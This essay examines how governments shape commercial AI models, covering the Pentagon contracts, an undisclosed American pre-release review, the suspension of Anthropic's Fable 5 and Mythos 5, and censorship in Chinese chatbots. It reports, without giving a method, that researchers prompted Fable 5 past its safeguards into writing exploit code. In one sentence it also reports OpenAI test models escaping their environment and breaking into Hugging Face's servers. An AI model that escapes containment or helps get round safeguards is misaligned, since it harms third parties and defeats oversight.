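On 27 February 2026, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI signed its agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI described three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. These look much like the limits the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic.

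The contract terms that OpenAI published are weaker than that description. They let the department use the system for all lawful purposes, and they prohibit the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. The department's main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and the department can rewrite it.

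The surveillance terms were also weak at first, and OpenAI strengthened them within days. The revised text is an improvement because it rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. However, "intentional" leaves room for surveillance that targets foreigners but also collects Americans' messages, which is the main complaint about Section 702. The text also ties the ban to existing law. The Intercept concluded that the drafting allows any use that the government considers legal. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because OpenAI, a rival, had just taken his company's customer.

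OpenAI's best defence is that it doesn't rely on the contract's wording alone. It says it runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and is not supplying versions with the guardrails off. The contract also places OpenAI engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. This could let OpenAI see more of how the military uses its models than Anthropic could. The engineers could equally end up fixing whatever gets in the military's way, including the models' refusals.

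The contract's "System Oversight" section might show which is more likely, but the government blacked out all of it. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section. In September, however, The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the missing section isn't evidence that they agreed to less oversight.

### Could a military model affect the public one?

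A model made for the military is a separate product, and changing it doesn't necessarily affect anyone else. Claude Gov, for example, has different safeguards from the commercial version of Claude. The commercial safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The equivalent safeguard on Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

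The difference caused trouble for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, in 2025, when the commercial model it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The case is a good argument for special versions, because a disease specialist may have excellent reasons to ask questions that a public chatbot should decline. Giving that specialist a different model is safer than loosening the restrictions on everyone's.

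Separate military versions of AI models seem to be spreading. In September 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had begun deploying "military-tuned" frontier models.

A change made for the Pentagon could still carry over to public models, though the ways this might happen are all hypothetical. Developers usually train one large model and then fine-tune copies of it for different customers. If a developer reduces refusals in the training that both copies share, rather than only in the military copy, the public copy will also refuse less. The 2025 contracts make this a little easier to imagine, because they let the Pentagon give companies test data and briefings to inform how they develop and release their technology. A company that measures its next general model against a military test will tend to choose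 training that raises the score. The public chatbot might then read satellite photographs better or be slightly more willing to discuss weapons.

Cost could have a similar effect, because maintaining two versions is expensive and a company with a large military customer might instead make one shared version slightly less restrictive. Someone could also steal the weights of a military model that rarely refuses requests, which would give people outside the military access to it even if the public chatbot stayed the same.

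A developer is unlikely to deliberately give the public a model with "minimal refusal rates". Such a model would help criminals, and the company would face lawsuits and bad publicity. A small shift in the public model's behavior on a few subjects is more plausible, partly because the developer might not think of it as a government request. Nothing The Intercept reported from the contracts shows that this has happened.

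## The unpublished American framework for reviewing AI models

A government review before release can delay a model, limit who gets it or lead the developer to change it, so it affects the public version directly, unlike the Pentagon's requests for military models. The American government set up such a review in the summer of 2026. It published the executive order that called for the review, but not the rules that officials then drew up and showed to selected companies.

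### The earlier testing agreements

Government testing of commercial AI models began with little controversy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI date from 5 May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as covering evaluations before release and other research.

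By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied copies with reduced or removed safeguards, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) explains that testers use these copies to find out what a model can do without its protections. If an ordinary model refuses a request to break into a server, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have done so. CAISI's copies resemble the model with "minimal refusal rates" that the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI, but CAISI uses them for measurement and the public never receives them.

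In May the government was still only testing models, not blocking their release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The newspaper expected the reviews to influence how and when new models reached the public. Six weeks later the government had forced one developer to withdraw two models and was about to ask another to hold one back.

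### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after infighting over how strict and how mandatory the testing should be had delayed it for weeks. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to design a review with these steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking and related tasks, and choose a threshold.
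2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is above the threshold. If it is, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

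In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", and public release presumably follows that stage, though news reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage can last, so a developer that went through every step could wait much longer than a month.

The framework is meant to be voluntary. Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This disclaimer is clear, but it has two limits. It covers only powers that might come from that section, so it doesn't stop an agency from using another law to block a model. The order's closing provisions also rule out any right that a private party could enforce in court, so a developer that found the review compulsory in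 practice could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the final decision went to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and not to a civilian body such as NIST. There is a good reason to choose the NSA, which employs many of the people best able to judge whether a model is dangerous at hacking. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and a model that finds unknown flaws in software is as useful for that as for defence. The order makes the government's access subject to requirements on "use" but does not state them. The public has no way to know whether the framework lets the NSA use a new model for its own operations during those 30 days. Nobody has produced evidence that it has done so, but Dual EC is a reason to ask, because there too the NSA advised on security while it stood to benefit from weak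 security.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico story that the government also asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily. That request probably came before the formal order, since Fable was no longer on the market afterwards.

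On **12 June**, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The department was using its power over exports, and American export rules have long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the lawsuit over the framework, the department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply and had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

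On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners". More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

**30 June.** The department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic made the order public within hours in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which Apple could not have done with its British notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official soon confirmed the letter had come from the Commerce Department. But the government withheld its reasons. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had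 described the evidence only verbally.

Anthropic thought the evidence was weak. In its first statement, it mentioned only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. In its later account, it also mentioned the exploit code, which makes the Amazon report sound more serious. But Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in playing down the evidence, said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the older and much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, attackers lost nothing when Fable 5 became unavailable.

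The government had a better argument for the suspension than the single exploit. Fable 5's safeguards were the main thing separating hundreds of millions of people from the hacking ability of Mythos 5, and officials who heard that someone had got past them could not know at first how far the method went. A short suspension while they checked was defensible, but the ninety minutes and the lack of written reasons are much harder to defend, particularly for a model the government had helped to test in the weeks before its launch.

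### What changed in Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model returned with a new classifier trained to recognise and block the behaviour in the Amazon report. The classifier stops that technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported, while Fable 5 was still offline, that certain questions about cybersecurity and biology had gone to Opus 4.8 from the start. The new classifier sent more requests there, including some harmless ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag ordinary coding and debugging work more often and promised to refine it.

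*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports user complaints that Fable 5 was blocking basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code. The coding complaints are consistent with the new classifier. The biology complaints are harder to explain because Anthropic's account of the fix doesn't mention biology. Some users may have run into safeguards that were already in place in June.

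It is unclear how much of this the government asked for. Anthropic wrote that it trained the classifier "working closely with the government", which could mean anything from showing officials the results to taking instructions from them. *Fable's Return and Fallout* treats the extra guardrails as part of an agreement with the government. People who spoke to Wingrove and Metz said officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks".

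The evidence strongly suggests that the government required some fix before it would let Fable 5 return. There is no public evidence that it specified a classifier, chose which requests the classifier should block, or asked for the extra false alarms. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. It is a little odd that the government would require a fix if its own researchers thought this of the old safeguards, but CAISI did not issue the order, and officials may have disagreed with one another.

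By the definition used for the other cases, this was a capability request, or close to one, because it changed what a public product does for all its users. It was not a backdoor, since Anthropic announced the classifier, users see a notice when it blocks them, and it gives nobody hidden access. The episode shows that a government able to switch off a commercial model can get the model's behaviour changed in eighteen days, without a law about AI. The public knows about the classifier mainly because Anthropic chose to write about it.

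An earlier product change would matter for data requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring that customers' data for that model be kept for 30 days. It said the purpose was to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards, and it did not attribute the policy to any government.

Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, assigning its own staff to help the testers, and reporting serious bypasses. It will share each new safeguard so that officials can test it, and show the government its threat reports before publishing them. These are reasonable commitments for a developer of dangerous technology, but they also create a permanent channel through which an official could suggest that a classifier block a little more. Such a suggestion would look like routine safety work to everyone involved.

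### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline and OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

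The stated reason was security. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's Sam Altman the day before the story appeared. According to the source's paraphrase, Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of government to have "tested and approved" the model, even though the process was voluntary.

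OpenAI confirmed the request when it launched the limited preview on 26 June, and said it had told the government which partners were taking part. It also said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company presented its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

Altman was blunter in a memo to employees, writing that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026), which put the first group at 20 partners. If a company shares a list of customers with officials and they decide who on it may have the product, they are controlling its sale rather than just being informed of it, at least as long as the company cooperates.

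The delay was short. Altman had hoped for a broad release a couple of weeks after the preview. The administration gave its permission on 7 July, a source told Axios for *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The model went on general release two days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI said it strengthened its protections before the preview and continued testing during it. As far as is publicly known, the government's request concerned access to GPT-5.6 and did not call for any particular change to the model.

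No law required OpenAI to agree, so this was an informal arrangement. But by the time of the request, everyone in the industry had seen the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's best models on a Friday evening, and OpenAI's executives would have found that hard to ignore. Fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic, according to the source who spoke to Axios.

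### The framework that companies saw and the public didn't

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this to reporters two days later but would not describe the framework's contents. The Next Web reported the official as saying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and the administration said it was talking to many other companies.

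On 4 August White House staff met with companies to go through the finished framework. The companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies that weren't invited knew no more about the framework than the public did.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported a few leaked details of the framework. Models under review would have to stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who opened them, and officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. The storage rules are sensible because a stolen copy of an unreleased model could do a lot of harm, especially if it lacked safeguards.

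The rest of what is known comes from the order, which says the framework should contain the confidentiality and security terms for the government's access and the procedure for choosing trusted partners. Nobody outside the process knows which models the framework covers, what happens if the government and a developer disagree about a model, or whether foreign governments can be partners. The reviews seem to cover only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, judging by the description in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy. If so, anyone can download a capable Chinese model that no American official has reviewed.

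The order led to a second body with unpublished terms. On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which government and companies share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. The press release named no participating company and cited no law authorising the programme.

### Thirty records and sixty pages

Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework from four agencies on 7 August, and sued on 1 September after receiving nothing. It called the reviews a "secret de facto regulatory regime". It said it wanted only the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the legal authority, not classified material such as the benchmark or the threshold.

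In September the two sides agreed on a narrower list of documents. The government then refused to hand over the key ones anyway, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The refusal came in a letter of 30 October from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, with an index describing each document. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through both. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

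| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI developers which trusted partners were cleared, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information that the government has properly classified, but the official who spoke to reporters in August had said the framework was unclassified. The official's statement and the use of Exemption 1 could both be right if parts of the document quote the classified threshold, or if officials classified the document after Protect Democracy asked for it. The government's rules have long allowed classification after a request if a senior official takes part in the decision. If only the quoted parts are classified,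 the government could normally black them out and release the rest, but it told Protect Democracy that no part of any record could be separated and released.

Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy, and the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act mainly protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, so it is a strange basis for withholding a framework that the government wrote and showed to companies.

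Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. The government has a good case for withholding the lists of trusted partners under this exemption, because it derived them from customer lists that the developers had submitted in confidence. OpenAI, for example, would not want Google to read its customer list.

Exemption 5 protects private advice inside the government, including legal advice and communications with the president. It suits the draft order, which includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, but suits the finished framework less well. The protection for internal debate covers opinions that officials exchange before they decide, and courts have long refused to let agencies use it to hide rules they apply. The protection for presidential communications is broader and may be the government's stronger argument, although showing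 the framework to companies weakens any claim that it was a private communication.

The government identified the draft of 24 May as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The public's only indication of the legal basis for the reviews is therefore a secret draft that predates the order. The NSA's surveillance programme after 2001 also rested on secret legal advice, which turned out to be flawed.

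The 28 emails and letters are probably the most informative entries in the index, even unread. They began on 25 June, more than a month before the framework existed, and continued until at least mid-September. Officials were therefore telling developers which customers they had cleared before the rules for clearing them were finished, and they continued after GPT-5.6 and both Anthropic models had gone back on sale. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

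Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions by 6 November. A judge could order the government to release some of the pages, or could read them privately first to check whether the exemptions apply.

### Necessary secrecy, or a licence under another name?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests. If the government published its hacking benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold while remaining dangerous in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. A foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worried American officials most. The government also has some reason to withhold the names of the trusted partners, since anyone trying to steal a powerful hacking model could target the organisations with early access to it.

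The danger is real. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy uses the same incident to argue for openness. OpenAI and two independent research groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks, so outside experts could start working on the problem, but those experts didn't know whether the government's review tested for it. The comparison is imperfect because a report on a past attack is safer to publish than a test for future ones, but it still makes it harder to believe that every sentence of the seven-page framework is too dangerous to publish.

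None of these reasons explains why the government has to hide the procedure, since an attacker gains nothing from knowing how a developer can appeal, how long a decision takes or which statute applies. Publishing these details would help smaller developers a lot, because they may have to go through a review that their larger competitors helped to write.

Whether the review amounts to a licence depends on what happens to a developer that declines. The order disclaims licensing, and no published document sets a penalty for declining. The review also covers only models with advanced hacking ability, and GPT-5.6 was held up for less than two weeks, which is less time than most licences take.

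In practice, developers seem to have little freedom to decline. Anthropic apparently refused a request to withdraw a model and then received an order to do it. The government can still use the export power behind that order, and the order's disclaimer doesn't limit it. The government has also shown, in its dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, that it will punish a developer by other means. For the few companies with models near the threshold, "voluntary" probably means choosing between a review on agreed terms and a suspension on terms set by the Commerce Department. That is close to a licensing system, but without the published criteria, written reasons and right of appeal that normally make one tolerable.

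In its June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress could pass such a law and still keep the benchmark classified. A developer could also find out what the unpublished seven-page framework means in practice by releasing a covered model without a review, but it would be risking its most valuable product.

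## Censorship built into Chinese chatbots

Chinese developers must get government approval before launching a public chatbot. Unlike the American review, this one has published rules, which ban broad kinds of political content and suggest how often a model should refuse to answer. The government does not publish its officials' test questions or its reasons for failing a model, and companies do not publish their lists of blocked words. China is the clearest working example of a state shaping the output of commercial models, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

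### The 2023 measures and registration

Seven government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the main rules in July 2023. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is an English translation. The rules cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, but exempt organisations that don't offer their models to the public there.

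Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with obscenity, ethnic hatred and false information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (for example, through further training) and report it to the authorities. The regulation is public, but it amounts to a capability request because the company has to change its product.

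Under Article 17, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. An earlier draft would have required the assessment for all public generative AI services, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The narrower wording still seems to cover any general chatbot. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration by November 2025.

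Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. The inspectors must keep any state or commercial secrets they learn confidential, which gives them a legal reason to tell the public very little.

### The numbers in the national standard

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, defines how well a model has to perform, which the measures don't. The government issued it in April 2025, after technical guidance and a draft in 2024, and it has been in force since 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Eight concern core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable medical information.

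| What the company or tester checks | Threshold | Part of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or "unhealthy" content in a source of training data | At most 5%, or the company may not use the source | Main text |
| Sampled answers that contain none of the 31 risks | At least 90% | Main text |
| List of sensitive keywords | At least 10,000, updated weekly | Reference appendix |
| Questions for testing the model's answers | At least 2,000, updated monthly | Reference appendix |
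| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, with at least 95% refused | Reference appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, with at most 5% refused | Reference appendix |

For the refusal tests, a tester draws at least 300 questions from each list. With exactly 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 15 permitted ones. The permitted list has to include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company must train its model to give acceptable answers on these subjects rather than decline to discuss China.

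The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before filtering. A company therefore can't rely entirely on a filter to remove forbidden content and has to build some of the control into the model. It can still leave a good deal to the filter, because the model passes even if up to 100 of 1,000 sampled answers contain a listed risk.

The standard is formally voluntary. A catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), lists it as "recommended", and the appendix offers only reference methods. But according to its introduction, the standard supports registration and testing, so companies seeking approval have good reason to follow it. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies are competing so hard. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

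The standard also tells developers to check their models regularly for backdoors, something Chinese officials also suspect in Nvidia's chips.

Even some of the formal rules are hard to obtain. The government finalised a companion standard on training data in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the full text when it published its translation of the draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*.

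### What companies learn only from officials

Most of what is known about the tests comes from anonymous employees. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and other companies submit their models for review. *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, a Language Log post that quotes the article at length, includes an account from an employee in Hangzhou. The employee said a special CAC team came to the company's office and ran the audit in a conference room. The company failed, and "the reason wasn't very clear", so its staff asked people at other companies what to change. It passed the second time, after months of what the employee called guessing and adjusting.

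The Wall Street Journal reported that month that the CAC required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, according to the extract in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. These figures are at least ten times the minimums in the standard that followed. If they are still accurate, a company that relied only on the published standard would be badly prepared.

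The regulator publicises some changes after companies make them. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign against "abuse" of AI. According to a CAC report quoted in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the company 360 improved how accurately its models blocked politically sensitive and pornographic content, and BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources. The quoted passage doesn't identify the sources or the newly blocked content.

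Leaks have revealed less about chatbots than headlines suggest. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes a database of 133,000 examples, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police, for a model that flags sensitive material. The system seems meant mainly to censor what citizens post online. The database shows which subjects someone wanted to detect, but it isn't a chatbot company's list of blocked words.

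Officials' day-to-day instructions are the least documented part of this censorship. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked several chatbots about a bullying incident that had led to a protest in the city of Jiangyou. ByteDance's Doubao gave some information with a warning. When the researchers used "soy sauce", a near-homophone of the city's name that internet users had adopted, DeepSeek refused to answer, while Baidu's Ernie and Moonshot's Kimi answered. If every company had received the same detailed orders, the responses should have been more alike, so the differences suggest that companies decide many of the details themselves, although some may have been slower to carry out an order.

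### Measuring refusals

In a 2026 study, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. The models dated from 2023 and 2025, and Pan and Xu asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events that China had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

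In Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model also described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that the researchers scored.

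Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a more precise method in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. The table shows the share of English requests that the models refused.

| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
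|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 Max | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain the difference between the columns, because the same model received the same request in both. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels instead.

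The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people *in support of* the government, compared with 23.6% of requests that only expressed support. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated a lot of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The chatbots are less selective, and refused about 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

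When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models refused less openly. They gave evasive or heavily qualified responses 23% of the time, compared with 2% in English, so counting only refusals makes the models look less censored in Chinese than they are.

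In a broader comparison in the same study, Liu and colleagues tested whether the Chinese models' extra refusals were concentrated in political requests rather than other harmful ones. The difference was too small to rule out chance, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

### Telling a filter from the model

A hosted chatbot may censor an answer because the model learned in training not to give it, or because the company runs a separate filter that blocks the question or deletes the answer. One way to tell which is to download the weights, run the model without the company's service and ask again. If the downloaded copy answers a question that the same version refuses on the website, the company is probably using a filter. If both refuse, the model probably learned to refuse in training.

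Another method is to compare the text a chatbot's website sends to the computer with the text it shows on the screen. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues did this with five Chinese chatbots in March 2025 by decrypting the traffic to and from their own browser, and they reported the results in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). They asked 80 questions, each in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated the whole set five times.

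When Qwen was asked who leads China, the server sent a full and accurate answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content. Since the model had answered the question, the censorship came from a filter.

The researchers found blocking at three points: when the user sent a question, around a web search, and while the answer was arriving. Four of the five services blocked the Chinese versions of "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" before the model could respond. They did the same with a question about "May 35th", code for 4 June, the date of the massacre. Filters on questions were very consistent, but filters on answers depended on how the model happened to word its reply.

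Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, and Doubao blocked only 14. The study counted only blocking by filters, and a filter has nothing to block if the model was trained to avoid the subject. Doubao's low count therefore doesn't show that it is the most open chatbot.

The open-source versions of these models lack the external filters, but they can still have political biases from training. Liu and colleagues tested two small downloadable models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which together refused 36.8% of requests about China and 22.2% of the foreign versions of those requests. Since Llama is American, the average doesn't show how much of the gap comes from Chinese training. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) gives a more direct example, in which Qwen 2.5 refused a question that was sensitive in China but answered one that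 was sensitive in France.

Whether censorship is in a filter or in the model's weights matters to people outside China. A filter affects only people who use the company's own service, though that can include foreigners. Ablove and colleagues found the same kinds of blocking in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Censorship in the weights is present wherever the model is used, including in products whose foreign makers never agreed to Chinese rules.

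### An order, caution or training data?

Finding where the censorship happens doesn't establish who wanted it. A skewed answer can come from an official's order, a company's fear of breaking a vague rule, or training data already shaped by censorship and state media. Some refusals have a more innocent explanation. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that a model was sometimes counted as refusing because it said it didn't know the politician in question.

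A chatbot's refusal to criticise a leader doesn't prove that a government ordered the refusal. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board which found that Claude, an American model, would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about China's leader, Thailand's king or Saudi Arabia's crown prince. There is no evidence that any of those governments asked Anthropic for these refusals.

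Training data can also bias answers even if no one instructs the developer to do so. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Chinese state media in the training data is a plausible cause.

Pan and Xu tried to test these explanations. If training data were the main cause, each model should behave very differently in Chinese and English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were weaker or built for different customers, they should also have done badly on the 30 less sensitive questions, but the gap shrank on those. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 measures took effect, refused least. That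 fits with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, which might explain the difference instead. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved a causal link.

Regulation very likely causes much of the censorship. The rules require it, officials test for it, and the regulator has publicised changes that companies made. Tracing any particular answer to an official is much harder. Someone at the company must have chosen to install the filter that hid Xi Jinping's name, but that could reflect an instruction or an engineer's decision that no answer about Xi was worth the risk. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek wouldn't give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. It is hard to imagine an official asking for that. A company that can fail an audit without learning why will block more than it was told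 to.

### The government's reasons and the critics' case

The measures' stated aims are to promote the healthy development of AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect citizens' rights. Parts of the system fit those aims well. The standard requires companies to get consent before training on personal information, guard against discrimination, and let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. The limit on refusals also protects users from chatbots that are too cautious to be useful.

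Some officials fear that heavy regulation would leave China behind, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). But the Journal's *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that the government also fears AI could destabilise society. According to Semafor, the authorities had recently removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months.

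Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, as it is for the American hacking benchmark, because companies could otherwise train their models just to pass. But this doesn't justify withholding the reasons for a failure, because a company needs them to fix the right problem.

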